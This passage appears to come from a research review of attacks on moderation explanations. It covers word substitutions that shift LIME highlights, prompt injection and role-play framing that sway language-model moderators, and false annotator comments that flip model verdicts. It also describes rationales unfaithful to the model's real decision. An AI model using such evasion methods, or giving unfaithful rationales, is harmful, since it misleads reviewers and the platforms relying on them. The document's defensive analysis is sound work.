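Neither attack covered LIME. Burger, Chen and Le first kept the text unchanged and varied only the number of copies that LIME makes. On average, its explanations differed from the default ones by 16 to 18 percent for short texts and by 28.5 percent for film reviews of around 230 words. A test that ignores this variation will count LIME's own noise as the effect of an attack.

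They then attacked LIME with a program called XAIFooler, which replaces only less important words. In a dataset of Twitter posts averaging 11 words, 87 to 93 percent of LIME's top two words stayed in the top two without any attack, depending on the model. After the attack, 71 to 78 percent did.

The published test closest to moderation is Burger and colleagues' trial on 300 posts from a Twitter hate-speech dataset. On average, 78 percent of LIME's top two words stayed in the top two after the attack. That is a loss of 0.44 words per post, so at least 56 percent of the posts kept both words. Burger and colleagues don't report how much LIME varied on these posts without an attack. If it varied as much as it did on the other Twitter posts, roughly half of the loss would have happened anyway.

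Their example also shows a small effect. Replacing "think" with "thinking" moved that word to first place, but lowered "liberals" only from first to second and "israeli" only from third to fourth. A reviewer would probably still see both words coloured. The edit also made the sentence ungrammatical.

In later work, *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) looked for the smallest change an attacker has to make and found that replacing a single word is sometimes enough. In one description of medical symptoms, changing "really" to "truly" reduced the similarity between LIME's explanations before and after the change to 49 percent. They used only 20 texts per dataset, and their minimum comes from the text that was easiest to attack, so it doesn't show how often one word would be enough.

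The answer also depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity between explanations. If an attack replaces "vomit" with "puked" and LIME then highlights "puked", a strict comparison counts this as a lost word, even though the meaning is the same to a reader. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, recalculated their results with synonyms counted as near matches. On medical descriptions, the attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero under a measure that compares each word's place in the ranking. It was still 24 percent under a measure that gives most weight to the top few words. The choice of measure therefore explains some, but not all, of the instability found in earlier studies.

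### How far this carries over to moderation

TextExplanationFooler needs a new explanation after each change it tries, which means one per word to find out which words matter and more for every replacement. For a 45-word news story, the average length in one of the datasets, that probably means more than a hundred explanations, and posters rarely see even one. An input-only attacker would therefore have to develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one, and the measured effects of transferred attacks are smaller. The attacker could train the substitute on public toxicity datasets, which *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) assumes attackers can get.

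Hiding the highlights from the people who write posts also helps against evasion. *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (2023) used LIME's explanations of hate-speech models to decide how to alter posts so that the models misclassified them.

The experiments also leave out how a post reaches a reviewer. They require the label to stay the same, and in the published examples the model's confidence in that label is usually very high. A platform may automatically remove a harmful post with such a high score, so the attacker needs both misleading highlights and a score in the range that goes to human review.

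Changing the highlights is also easier than moving them onto chosen words. TextExplanationFooler succeeds if the scores change in any direction, and many of those changes would be useless to an attacker. If the strongest colour moved from "Kill" to "councillors", the reviewer would still look at the threat. Noppel calls an attack targeted if it aims for a particular explanation and untargeted if any change will do. According to Noppel, imperceptible changes to an input can produce whatever explanation the attacker wants, but the work deals mainly with images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Text offers far fewer possible changes, and readers notice many of them. No published attack appears to move a text's highlights onto words the attacker chooses, though one may exist.

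An attacker might only need to get one incriminating word out of the highlights, which XAIFooler sometimes did. An attacker could also make many versions of a post using a substitute model and publish the one with the most innocent-looking highlights. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would work against a different filter.

News and reviews may also be a poor guide to toxic posts. A film review usually has many words that suggest the same verdict, so the highlights can shift among them. The verdict on an insult may depend on one slur, and most synonyms for a slur are also slurs, which would make highlights on openly abusive posts harder to shift. Highlights on veiled threats and sarcasm may be easier to shift, as they are in reviews. These are inferences, which an operator could test by running the same attack separately on explicit and implicit abuse.

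No reviewers made decisions in any of the attack experiments. A low correlation only describes how two lists of numbers relate, so the effect on people must be measured separately.

Highlights are also less practical for language-model moderators than for small classifiers. If each copy LIME makes needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and policy, 5,000 copies use 10 million tokens. At about four cents per million tokens, the price of the commercial judge described earlier, each explanation would cost about 40 cents. A platform that moderates with a language model is therefore more likely to show a written rationale.

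### Repeating the explanation on paraphrases

A defender can reword a post several times without changing its meaning, produce highlights for each version and compare the top few words. If "Kill" ranks first in four paraphrases of the tax post but isn't highlighted in the original, the original's wording has probably distorted the highlights. The comparison should count synonyms as matches. People should check a sample of the paraphrases, because automatic rewording can change a post's meaning, for example by replacing "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton".

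The operator has to know how much the highlights vary on ordinary posts before drawing conclusions from a suspicious one. Measuring this requires running LIME repeatedly on unchanged posts, then on paraphrases of harmless and harmful posts that weren't written to mislead. The operator should keep the results for short and long posts separate.

When crafted posts are rare, even a fairly accurate check will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 posts have been crafted to move the highlights, and 5 percent of ordinary posts fail the check. The check would flag about 500 ordinary posts, so even if it caught all 10 crafted ones, 98 percent of its alarms would be false. A failed check is therefore a poor reason to punish the author, though it is still a good reason to distrust the post's highlights.

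This check misses explanations that are consistently wrong. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these articles could reveal the label, and the model learned to predict it with over 97 percent accuracy. The articles made up 7.9 percent of all words, yet received only 8.6 percent of the model's attention. Highlights based on attention would have hidden the real reason for nearly every decision, even with no attacker involved, and could still have looked stable.

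### Comparing explanation methods

Comparing highlights from two methods can reveal an attack aimed at only one of them. The transfer results suggest that such an attack usually affects other methods less. Integrated gradients is better paired with LIME than with saliency, because saliency also relies on gradients and the two may fail together.

Explanation methods disagree even without an attack, which makes tampering harder to identify. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a classifier on comments from news sites and compared integrated gradients with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution using a method from game theory. SHAP gave most of the credit to a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it across more words. For one comment that the model rated 99.7 percent likely to be harmless, the words with the highest integrated-gradients scores were "away",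 "war", "to" and "firms". A reviewer might mistake those highlights for a sign of tampering, although nobody had attacked the model.

Dhara and Sheth looked closely at only a few comments, so their study doesn't establish how much the two sets of highlights normally disagree. An operator has to measure this on its own posts and look for cases well outside the usual range. Agreement doesn't prove safety, since a transferred attack can change both sets.

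*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) offers some evidence for platforms that can use only one explanation method. It compared several kinds using a removal test and a user study. Methods that alter the input and measure how the score changes, such as LIME, performed best, followed by gradient-based and then attention-based methods. The comparison used ordinary posts, so it does not show which kind best resists manipulation.

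### Deleting the highlighted words

If the highlights are right, removing the highlighted words should lower the score. The simplest version, which *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) calls leave-one-out, removes one word at a time:

**importance of a word = score of the full post − score without that word**

Suppose that deleting "increasing" and "taxes" from the altered tax post lowers the score only from 0.69 to 0.67, while deleting "Kill" lowers it to 0.12. The highlights are then wrong, and the system could discard them before the reviewer sees the post.

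Removing words one at a time misses cases where any one of several words is enough to trigger the filter. If a post contains two slurs, the filter may give it the same score when either one is removed, so both look unimportant. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that deleting a single word has only a marginal effect on a classifier's accuracy. It is better to delete all the highlighted words together and compare the drop in score with the drops from several random deletions of the same number of words.

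Deleting a word can also leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. One alternative is to replace each word with words that a language model predicts from the rest of the sentence. But *Double Trouble* shows that this hides the importance of predictable words. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the language model puts "hot" and "air" back, so both words always get importance scores close to zero.

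A deletion check can also pass when the attack has worked. Suppose deleting "taxes" from the altered post lowers its score from 0.69 to 0.20. The filter is relying on "taxes", so the highlights are faithful, but they still draw the reviewer's attention away from the threat. The rewording has changed which words the filter relies on, as well as which words are highlighted.

The published attacks don't clearly separate unfaithful explanations from real changes in how the model processes the text. Ivankay and colleagues treat changed word scores as a sign that the explanations are unfaithful, because they assume that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations. But a model may process two similar sentences quite differently. Running the deletion check on the original and altered texts would show which has happened.

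Paraphrasing helps with the case that deletion misses, where the filter relies on "taxes" only because of one particular wording. Most paraphrases should then make "Kill" the top highlight again. An attacker who knows about both checks would need a post whose highlights stay misleading however the defender rewords it, which is probably much harder to write. None of these studies tested an attacker who was trying to pass the checks, so an operator should test this itself.

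## Checking whether written rationales can be manipulated

Rewording a post can change which words are highlighted, but the attacker has little control over which ones. A written rationale may be easier to steer, because the language model can repeat whatever the attacker wrote about the post's meaning. If the person threatening the councillor adds a line calling the threat satire, the rationale shown to the reviewer may also describe it as satire.

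No published test appears to show that an ordinary poster can make a moderation model give reviewers a false reason chosen by the poster. The closest evidence comes from work on altered images and on text injected into posts, and from a study in which false reviewer comments led models to abandon correct answers.

### How a post can shape a rationale

Moderation rules often make exceptions for people who quote, mock or condemn hateful words. *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks hate-speech decisions into a checklist, includes a separate question about whether the speaker endorses the words. Without that question, a filter wrongly flags people who report or analyse abuse. But an attacker can use the exception to disguise hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes one type of failure in which a service passed hateful comments as counter-speech, meaning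 replies that oppose someone else's hate.

In-group speech is a similar exception, because members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur to express pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026) tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Models that misjudge genuine in-group speech this often probably can't recognise imitations of it either. Chance and Chang didn't test this, because the annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group.

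An author can also imitate signs of authority, such as a notice that a moderator has already cleared the post. Most human reviewers would know that real notices don't appear inside posts. A language model can identify who wrote each piece of text only from its wording and position.

An attacker may use prompt injection to ask the model for a particular verdict or only for a particular reason. A test that scores only verdicts, like Orenstein and Birman's test of bot detectors, would miss an attack that changes only the reason.

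A platform can try to remove injected instructions, but a claim to be satire may be true, so the system has to consider it.

### Misled models and unused reasons

Suppose the model passes the threat to the councillor and writes, "This is satire about local politics." If the satire label changed how the model interpreted the threat, the rationale is faithful, but the post's author has misled the model about the content. If the model would have passed the threat anyway, perhaps because of the phrase "front-row seat", and used the label only as a justification, the rationale is unfaithful.

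The reviewer reads the same sentence in both cases, but the operator needs a different fix for each. If the label misled the model, the filter gives too much weight to what authors claim about their posts. If the model never used the label, correcting that weight won't stop it from passing the threat.

To test whether a satire label changes a model's decisions or only its rationales, the operator can run three versions of each threat: the original, one with the label, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. In a hypothetical test of 200 threats, the model allows 20 in their original form, 22 with the neutral sentence and 50 with the label, so the label gets about 28 more threats through than the neutral sentence does. If 45 of the 50 rationales mention satire, at least 17 of those are for threats the model would have allowed anyway, where the label changed the stated reason but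 probably not the decision.

The operator should also compare rationales for the threats that the model still flags. The label might change the rationale from "threat to kill a named person" to "joke in poor taste", which could lead a reviewer to clear the post. Running unchanged posts through the model several times shows how much the rationales vary by chance.

### Direct tests of written explanations

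In *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro attacked a model that names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence explaining its answer. Their program changed colours or applied filters to the photograph, guided only by the model's output. They used 1,829 photographs that the model had originally got right. The most successful method changed the explanation but not the named activity in 77.53 percent of cases. Another method changed the named activity while the explanation stayed similar in 64.62 percent of cases.

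The explanations were loosely connected to the answers even when the attack did not target the explanations. When the program tried only to change the activity named in the answer, the explanation stayed similar to the original in about a third of the successful attacks.

The 77.53 percent figure includes some fairly small changes. Eleven people rated how similar pairs of explanations were, and the researchers counted an explanation as changed if its similarity to the original was at or below the level people typically called "somehow similar". When the program also had to keep the picture close to the original, it changed the explanation in only about half of cases. It accepted any different explanation, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could choose the new one. The program also needed to see the explanation after each of up to 1,000 attempts per picture, whereas posters rarely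 see any explanation.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a text moderator. The researchers asked DeepSeek-v3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to check 1,400 posts against twelve policies and give a reason of up to 20 words. They then repeated the test with extra text in front of the posts. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each policy.

| Text added to the posts | Macro F1 | Violations found in harmful posts | Harmless posts passed |
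|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 86% | 97% |
| Claim that the post breaks no rule | 0.56 | 83% | 96% |
| Fictional framing | 0.54 | 80% | 93% |
| Instruction to reverse the verdicts | 0.53 | 78% | 89% |
| Role-play as a model without safety rules | 0.42 | 64% | 72% |

Only role-play seriously impaired the model's moderation. The figures for harmful posts count violations, and many posts contained more than one. The model passes a post as safe only when it finds none of the post's violations, so it passed at most 14 percent of harmful posts without an attack and at most 36 percent under role-play. Under role-play, the model also flagged 28 percent of harmless posts, up from 3 percent, so the attack made it less accurate in general, not just more lenient.

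In a separate task with rules that varied by context, fake system messages claiming to suspend the rules lowered average F1 only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

Dong and colleagues scored the model's labels but not its reasons. In one example they print, the post's author claims that the post breaks no rule, then writes about giving a crying baby a pizza cutter. The correct label was graphic violence, but the model passed the post as personal frustration "without violating policies". The reason repeats the author's claim, which is what an explanation attack would aim for. But the example doesn't include the model's answer to the same post without the claim, and a model might write much the same about any post it passes. The required format also put the verdict before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict.

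DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of the three models that labelled the benchmark, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. This probably inflates its score without an attack.

If the model reasoned before answering, its reasons could at least affect the verdict, but reasoning first can also make the verdict worse. With DeepSeek's "thinking mode" on, macro F1 on unaltered posts fell from 0.57 to 0.47, and an answer took about 70 seconds instead of 10. However, average F1 on the task with varying rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

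Chance and Chang provide further evidence that a model's reasons and decisions can change separately, though they varied the operator's instructions rather than the post. They compared a basic prompt with one that also defined reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Better-sounding rationales after a policy update are therefore not enough to show that the decisions have improved.

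### Style attacks on language-model judges

Developers use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and an answer's style can influence their scores. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes only the style of answers, such as their length or tone. The program chooses from eight kinds of edit. It favours those with the highest estimated gain in score, but also tries ones whose effect is still uncertain. After each edit, it uses the judge's new score to improve its estimates.

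The program could query a judge only 25 times. More than 65 percent of its attacks raised the score without changing the meaning, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. It also evaded detectors that checked the judges' explanations for signs of manipulation. This suggests that the explanations gave other reasons for score increases that style had caused, although the detectors may simply have been weak.

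A small change in score could matter in moderation. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, lowering a post's score from 0.22 to 0.19 would leave it up instead of sending it to a reviewer. But this attack relies on seeing the score, and most posters don't see it. An attack developed on one judge also did not readily work on another, because each had its own weaknesses. Grading an answer differs from recognising a threat, and nobody seems to have tried these style changes on a moderation model.

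### False comments from a reviewer

The largest measured effects come from the August 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, in which someone posing as a trained annotator tells a model that its correct answer is wrong. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on one dataset of social media posts involving stereotypes, before and after the type of comment that reduced its accuracy most. Gemini 2.5 lost the most accuracy after a comment proposing a different standard for hate, while the other models lost the most after the combined attack, which added a misleading reason.

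| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.88 → 63.37 | 77.66 → 56.14 | 90.11 → 70.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.75 → 43.68 | 89.28 → 53.75 | 80.22 → 33.61 |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.62 → 37.64 | 82.51 → 34.07 | 88.74 → 41.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.25 → 45.05 | 65.02 → 59.80 | 91.48 → 30.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.87 → 22.25 | 85.16 → 38.10 | 66.58 → 6.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.99 → 4.17 | 75.09 → 0.82 | 70.88 → 7.51 |

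Guessing would give about 50 percent, so Qwen3 and Llama must have mostly adopted the reviewer's answer. On the other dataset, which contains more implicit hate, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.21 to 52.71 percent and Gemini 2.5 from 76.46 to 32.36 percent.

The models were generally more vulnerable to smearing, but not in every test. In the table, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3 lost more accuracy on normal posts than on hateful ones, while GPT-5.1 and Claude lost about the same on both. GPT-5.1 was clearly more vulnerable to smearing on the other dataset, where its accuracy fell from 77 to 45 percent on normal posts and from 76 to 61 percent on hateful ones.

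Some models were misled even by comments that gave no argument. A comment containing only the annotator's label lowered Claude's accuracy from 86 to 42 percent, but GPT-5.1's only from 84 to 81. Lu and colleagues didn't test the same comments attributed to an ordinary user, so we can't tell how much the supposed annotator's authority mattered.

When the researchers inspected cases by hand, they found that the kinds of comment also worked on somewhat different posts. Misleading reasons tended to work on short or ambiguous posts, where they supplied a meaning. New standards tended to work when the meaning was fairly clear but the model could draw the line between allowed and prohibited content in more than one place. An author can easily suggest a meaning within a post, while an appeal also gives them room to argue for a different standard.

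A model can also become confident in the wrong answer. Llama's average probability for the correct label on hateful posts fell from about 0.90 to 0.01 after an attack comment proposed a new standard. A rule that escalates only uncertain cases would miss nearly all of these errors.

Larger models were not safer in Lu and colleagues' comparison of three sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy without an attack rose with size from 65 to 79 percent, but accuracy under the combined attack fell from 43 to 20 percent. The smallest model did better under attack mainly because it called most posts hateful, which was right for half of them.

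In tests on Qwen3 and Gemma, comments that supported the correct label raised accuracy by an average of about 15 points, while false comments lowered it by about 26. Based on those averages, feeding comments back to the model improves its accuracy only if at least 64 percent of them are right.

The researchers also asked Qwen3 to explain its final decisions. Under the combined attack, its explanations mentioned that its answer had changed in 60.5 percent of cases on the first dataset. On the other dataset, after comments that only proposed a new standard, they mentioned a change in just 7.9 percent of cases. In another 33.9 percent, they cited new evidence from the post for the reviewer's answer without mentioning a change. The next reviewer would see an apparently independent reading of the post, with no sign that a comment had influenced it. This may happen more often in practice, because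 the study's request for an explanation told the model whether its answer had changed, which made it more likely to mention the change.

This attacker writes to the model as a reviewer, so the study doesn't show what a post alone can do. Dong and colleagues found that fake system messages had a weak effect, which suggests that text inside a post may influence a model less, but they tested a different model and task. The closed models in the study also have successors, such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, which Majumdar and colleagues tested on ordinary posts. To know whether a newer model is more resistant, an operator would have to repeat the attack on it.

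### Separating the post from the instructions

An operator can put the post in a marked field and tell the model to treat everything inside it as material to judge. This takes almost no effort, but the model may still follow instructions in the field. Dong and colleagues placed each post under its own heading, and role-play still lowered the scores.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 language model agents with attack text hidden in the material they worked on. Greater capability alone did not make them resistant, and they rarely refused explicitly. Safety classifiers designed for chat also worked poorly on the hidden text. Moderation models usually have a narrower task than these agents, but an operator should still test any injection detector on real posts before relying on it.

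A stronger form of separation takes the final decision away from the language model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team) describes such a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model copies out the suspicious passages and records the post's main claim, topic and type of expression. A search program then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. The system counts the label of each case that is similar enough as a vote, and sends the post to a person if no case is similar enough.

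An instruction in the post can't directly control this vote. The library also stores the reason for each past decision, so a reviewer could read a reason that the post's author did not help write. The author can still influence which cases match by misleading the model that writes the summary, for instance into recording a threat as satire.

### Tying claims to quoted words and rules

The operator can require the model to support each claim in a rationale with quotations from the post and the policy rule. A simple program can then check that both quotations are genuine. This catches invented evidence, such as an apology the post's author never wrote.

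*HateXScore* (2026) scores explanations on whether they quote the post, name the target group and support the label. In one example, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.5 when the quoted insult was replaced with words that weren't in the post, and also when the explanation didn't name the target group. But the explanation that scored 1.0 called the post hateful, although the post condemned the Ku Klux Klan and was apparently labelled "non-hateful". An explanation can therefore quote accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. Citing a real rule doesn't ensure a correct verdict either, because the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested cited real rules for opposite verdicts on the same post.

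An attacker can supply the words that a rationale quotes. If the threat carries a satire label, a rationale that quotes the label passes a check that the quoted words appear in the post. The operator could tell the model not to accept an author's description of the post as sufficient evidence, and to quote the most threatening words and explain why an exception covers them. The reviewer would then at least see "killed on Saturday" beside the claim of satire. A checklist like the one in *xList-Hate* would also help, because the reviewer can examine the answer about endorsement separately. None of these studies tested such requirements against an attacker.

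### A second model that sees only the evidence

A second model could assess the quoted evidence without access to the full post or the first model's rationale. An injected instruction would reach the second model only if the first model included it in the evidence. If the two models reached different decisions, a person would review the case, with neither rationale presented as settled.

If the second model received only the words "killed on Saturday", it would flag the harmless boxing reply as well as the threat to the councillor. It should also receive the photograph, the surrounding conversation and the identity of the target, which the platform can check, but not the author's unsupported claim to be joking. Satire and in-group speech are harder, because removing the author's framing may remove the context that makes the post acceptable. The first model could also leave out the incriminating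 words, so ordinary software should select some of the evidence independently of that model.

The second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model passes 20 of 100 disguised threats and the second would pass 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 6 threats get past both models, but if the second misses everything the first misses, all 20 do. Yang and colleagues found that judges have different weaknesses, which is a reason to choose models from different developers. These studies didn't test this two-model design on moderation, so an operator would have to run its own attacks to measure how often both models miss the same threats.

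### Defensive instructions and training

Defensive instructions only partly countered the false-feedback attack. After the combined attack, Lu and colleagues either asked the model to recheck its answer and ignore any instructions in the comment, or told it to set the comment aside and judge only the text. On the first dataset, the attack had cut Qwen3's accuracy from 76 to 22 percent. Asking it to recheck raised accuracy to 28 percent, and telling it to set the comment aside raised it to 44 percent. Gemma's accuracy had fallen from 78 to 47 percent in this test, and either instruction raised it to about 50 percent.

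Instructing Qwen3 to set the comment aside raised its accuracy from 6 to 47 percent on normal posts, but only from 38 to 42 percent on hateful ones. The instruction therefore helped much more against smearing than against whitewashing. A neutral request to reconsider did not help, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9 to 14 percent.

*INFUSE* also found that defensive instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, but their effect on the agents' ordinary work varied between models. Operators should therefore test each instruction on both ordinary posts and attacks.

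The operator could instead start a new session with only the post and the policy. This prevents a reviewer's false comments from influencing the model, but it also excludes honest comments that could correct it.

Training worked much better than instructions. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of reviewers disputing an answer. Under the combined attack on the first dataset, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 22 to 85 percent, Llama's from 4 to 86 and Gemma 3's from 33 to 86. Each fine-tuned model scored within about three points of its accuracy without an attack.

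The training examples resembled the attack, so attack comments written in another way might work better. The results after training don't include honest corrections, so the models may also have learned to ignore reviewers altogether. An operator that fine-tunes its model should check that the model still changes its answer when the reviewer is right.

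## Measuring how misleading explanations affect reviewers

A false explanation that the threat to the councillor is satire helps the attacker only if it leads a reviewer to clear a post they would otherwise have removed. Several experiments have measured how people respond to wrong explanations, but most participants were members of the public, who lack a moderator's training and workload. The researchers controlled what participants saw, so the results show the effect of reading a misleading explanation, not whether a post could cause the system to produce one.

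### Explanations that argue for the wrong label

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, came closest to testing this on moderation. They took 100 tweets that three annotators had each labelled hateful or normal. The annotators had disagreed on half of them. For each tweet, GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, wrote one explanation of why it was hateful and another of why it wasn't, regardless of which was true. The researchers then recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two crowdwork sites. Each person rated one tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with or without an explanation.

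The table shows the average ratings. For the step-by-step explanations, the prompt told GPT-3 to reason in steps, which made its arguments longer.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
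| Step-by-step argument that it is not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |

A short argument for the wrong label raised the rating of non-hateful tweets by 0.48, which is the goal of smearing, and lowered the rating of hateful tweets by 0.39, which is the goal of whitewashing. Both shifts are statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of the scale, and the hateful tweets still averaged well above the midpoint of 3. The non-hateful tweets had also started slightly above the midpoint, probably because some contained slurs and the original annotators had disagreed about half of them.

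People also rated how persuasive the explanations were. Among those arguing that hateful tweets weren't hateful, the short explanations scored only 2.33 out of 5 and the step-by-step ones 2.79. Yet the short ones lowered the hatefulness rating by 0.39, while the step-by-step ones lowered it by only 0.15, a drop that could be chance. Asking reviewers whether an explanation convinced them is therefore probably a poor way to measure its effect.

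Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20 percent of tweets. They took the majority label from each set of three ratings and counted the tweets whose label changed when an explanation was shown. But different people rated the tweets each time, so a label could change for that reason alone. In one tweet, a user told a critic to ban Nazis before worrying about the user's posts. Without an explanation, the tweet received ratings of 2, 2 and 4, so the majority considered it not hateful. Three other people, who had read an argument that it was hateful, rated it 4, 1 and 4. The label changed to hateful, even though one of them rated the tweet lower than anyone in the first group had.

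Ordinary disagreement could account for nearly all of the 20 percent. Suppose each person gives a tweet its usual label 80 percent of the time. The majority of three people then gives that label with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Two separate groups of three would disagree on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or roughly 19 percent of tweets, even if nobody read an explanation. A second round of ratings without explanations would have measured this disagreement directly, but the study didn't include one.

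The average ratings are stronger evidence, because they moved in opposite directions depending on the explanation. The same non-hateful tweets averaged 3.64 with one short explanation and 2.73 with the other, a difference that chance disagreement is unlikely to produce. The difference was smaller for hateful tweets, which averaged 3.94 and 3.57. When people saw both short explanations side by side, the averages were within 0.02 of those with no explanation.

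So a one-sided explanation can sway people's judgement of hateful content. It is less clear how much it would sway a moderator, since these raters had a one-sentence definition of hate instead of a detailed policy, and their ratings had no consequences for the tweet.

### Trust in wrong answers

The 2026 study by Fan and colleagues measured people's trust in an AI's answers rather than the decisions they made. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The AI's answer was right in 10 cases and wrong in 30. A language model wrote the explanations in set styles, such as citing statistics or flattering the reader, and the researchers filtered out those that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

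Fan and colleagues define the trust gap, which they call the trust miscalibration gap, as:

**ΔT(q, s) = Eᵤ[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − Eᵤ[T(u, q, e_B(q))]**

T is the trust that participant u reports on question q, and Eᵤ is the average over participants. The adversarial explanation e_A argues for a wrong answer using persuasion strategy s, and e_B is an ordinary explanation of the right answer. A gap of zero means people trust wrong and right answers equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong ones more. The table shows the same subtraction for several groups of trials.

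| Trials | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |

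The study's main claim, that people trust wrong answers almost as much as right ones, comes from the first row, which covers about 65 percent of trials. Across all trials, people trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones, so they did notice some of the errors.

The 65 percent are also not a random selection. Someone who knew the answer would probably cite their own knowledge as the reason for their rating. That leaves mostly trials in which the participant couldn't check the answer. People who can't check an answer have little reason to trust a right one more than a wrong one, so the result is most relevant to reviewers who don't know the slang in a post or the events it refers to.

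On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. Applying a written policy to a post is probably more like law than biology, and that similarity would favour the reviewer. But each subject had its own questions, so the subject may not explain the differences between law and biology.

The most persuasive explanations generally combined a neutral tone with citations or statistics, while flattery and sympathy tended to work less well. A moderation rationale that cites a rule in a neutral tone already has much of this style, so an attacker would only have to change its content.

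Trust also fell over the session, from about 4.9 on the first tasks to 4.5 on the last. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, which gave participants many chances to become suspicious. A reviewer would see misleading explanations much less often and might trust them more. Fan and colleagues report that trust rose above 5.8 after ten "non-attack" tasks in a row, but each participant had only ten right answers, in random order among forty, so ten in a row would almost never occur. The runs probably count answers that the participant trusted. If so, they mostly show that participants who trusted earlier answers also trusted later ones.

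Self-reported trust is also a weak substitute for a decision. A rating of 4.5 is just above the middle of a seven-point scale, and the study didn't measure whether participants would have acted on the answer. Because every answer came with an explanation, the study also doesn't show how much they would have trusted the wrong answers alone.

### Separating the explanation from the verdict

A reviewer who approves a threatening post after reading "Safe: this is satire" may have relied on the verdict, "safe", and ignored the explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment needs one group that sees only the verdict.

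Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had no such group but measured the combined effect. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether difficult claims, written to fool fact-checkers, were true. People without help were right 59 percent of the time, and those who read a paragraph from ChatGPT were right 74 percent. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78 percent of the claims.

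The average obscures a drop in accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read its explanations of those claims were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people without help. On the claims it got right, the figures were 87 and 61 percent. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they apparently didn't notice that the wrong ones needed more attention.

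For a platform that faces attacks, the drop in reviewer accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more than the average effect of explanations, because any post that deceives the model is a case the AI gets wrong. An operator could truthfully report that explanations make reviewers more accurate overall, even though they make reviewers less accurate on the attacker's posts.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did separate the two effects in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI's feedback and could then revise their rating. About half saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while the others also saw a reason. Because each person gave a rating before and after the feedback, differences of opinion between people can't explain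 the changes, though they could in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. This may be partly because honest feedback more often agrees with what people already think, which leaves less room for their ratings to change. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not reliably protected.

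Danry and colleagues also selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect that good deceptive explanations can have. At least one item may have the wrong answer. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This may be a mistake in one printed example, but any similar errors among the test items would make deception look more persuasive than it is.

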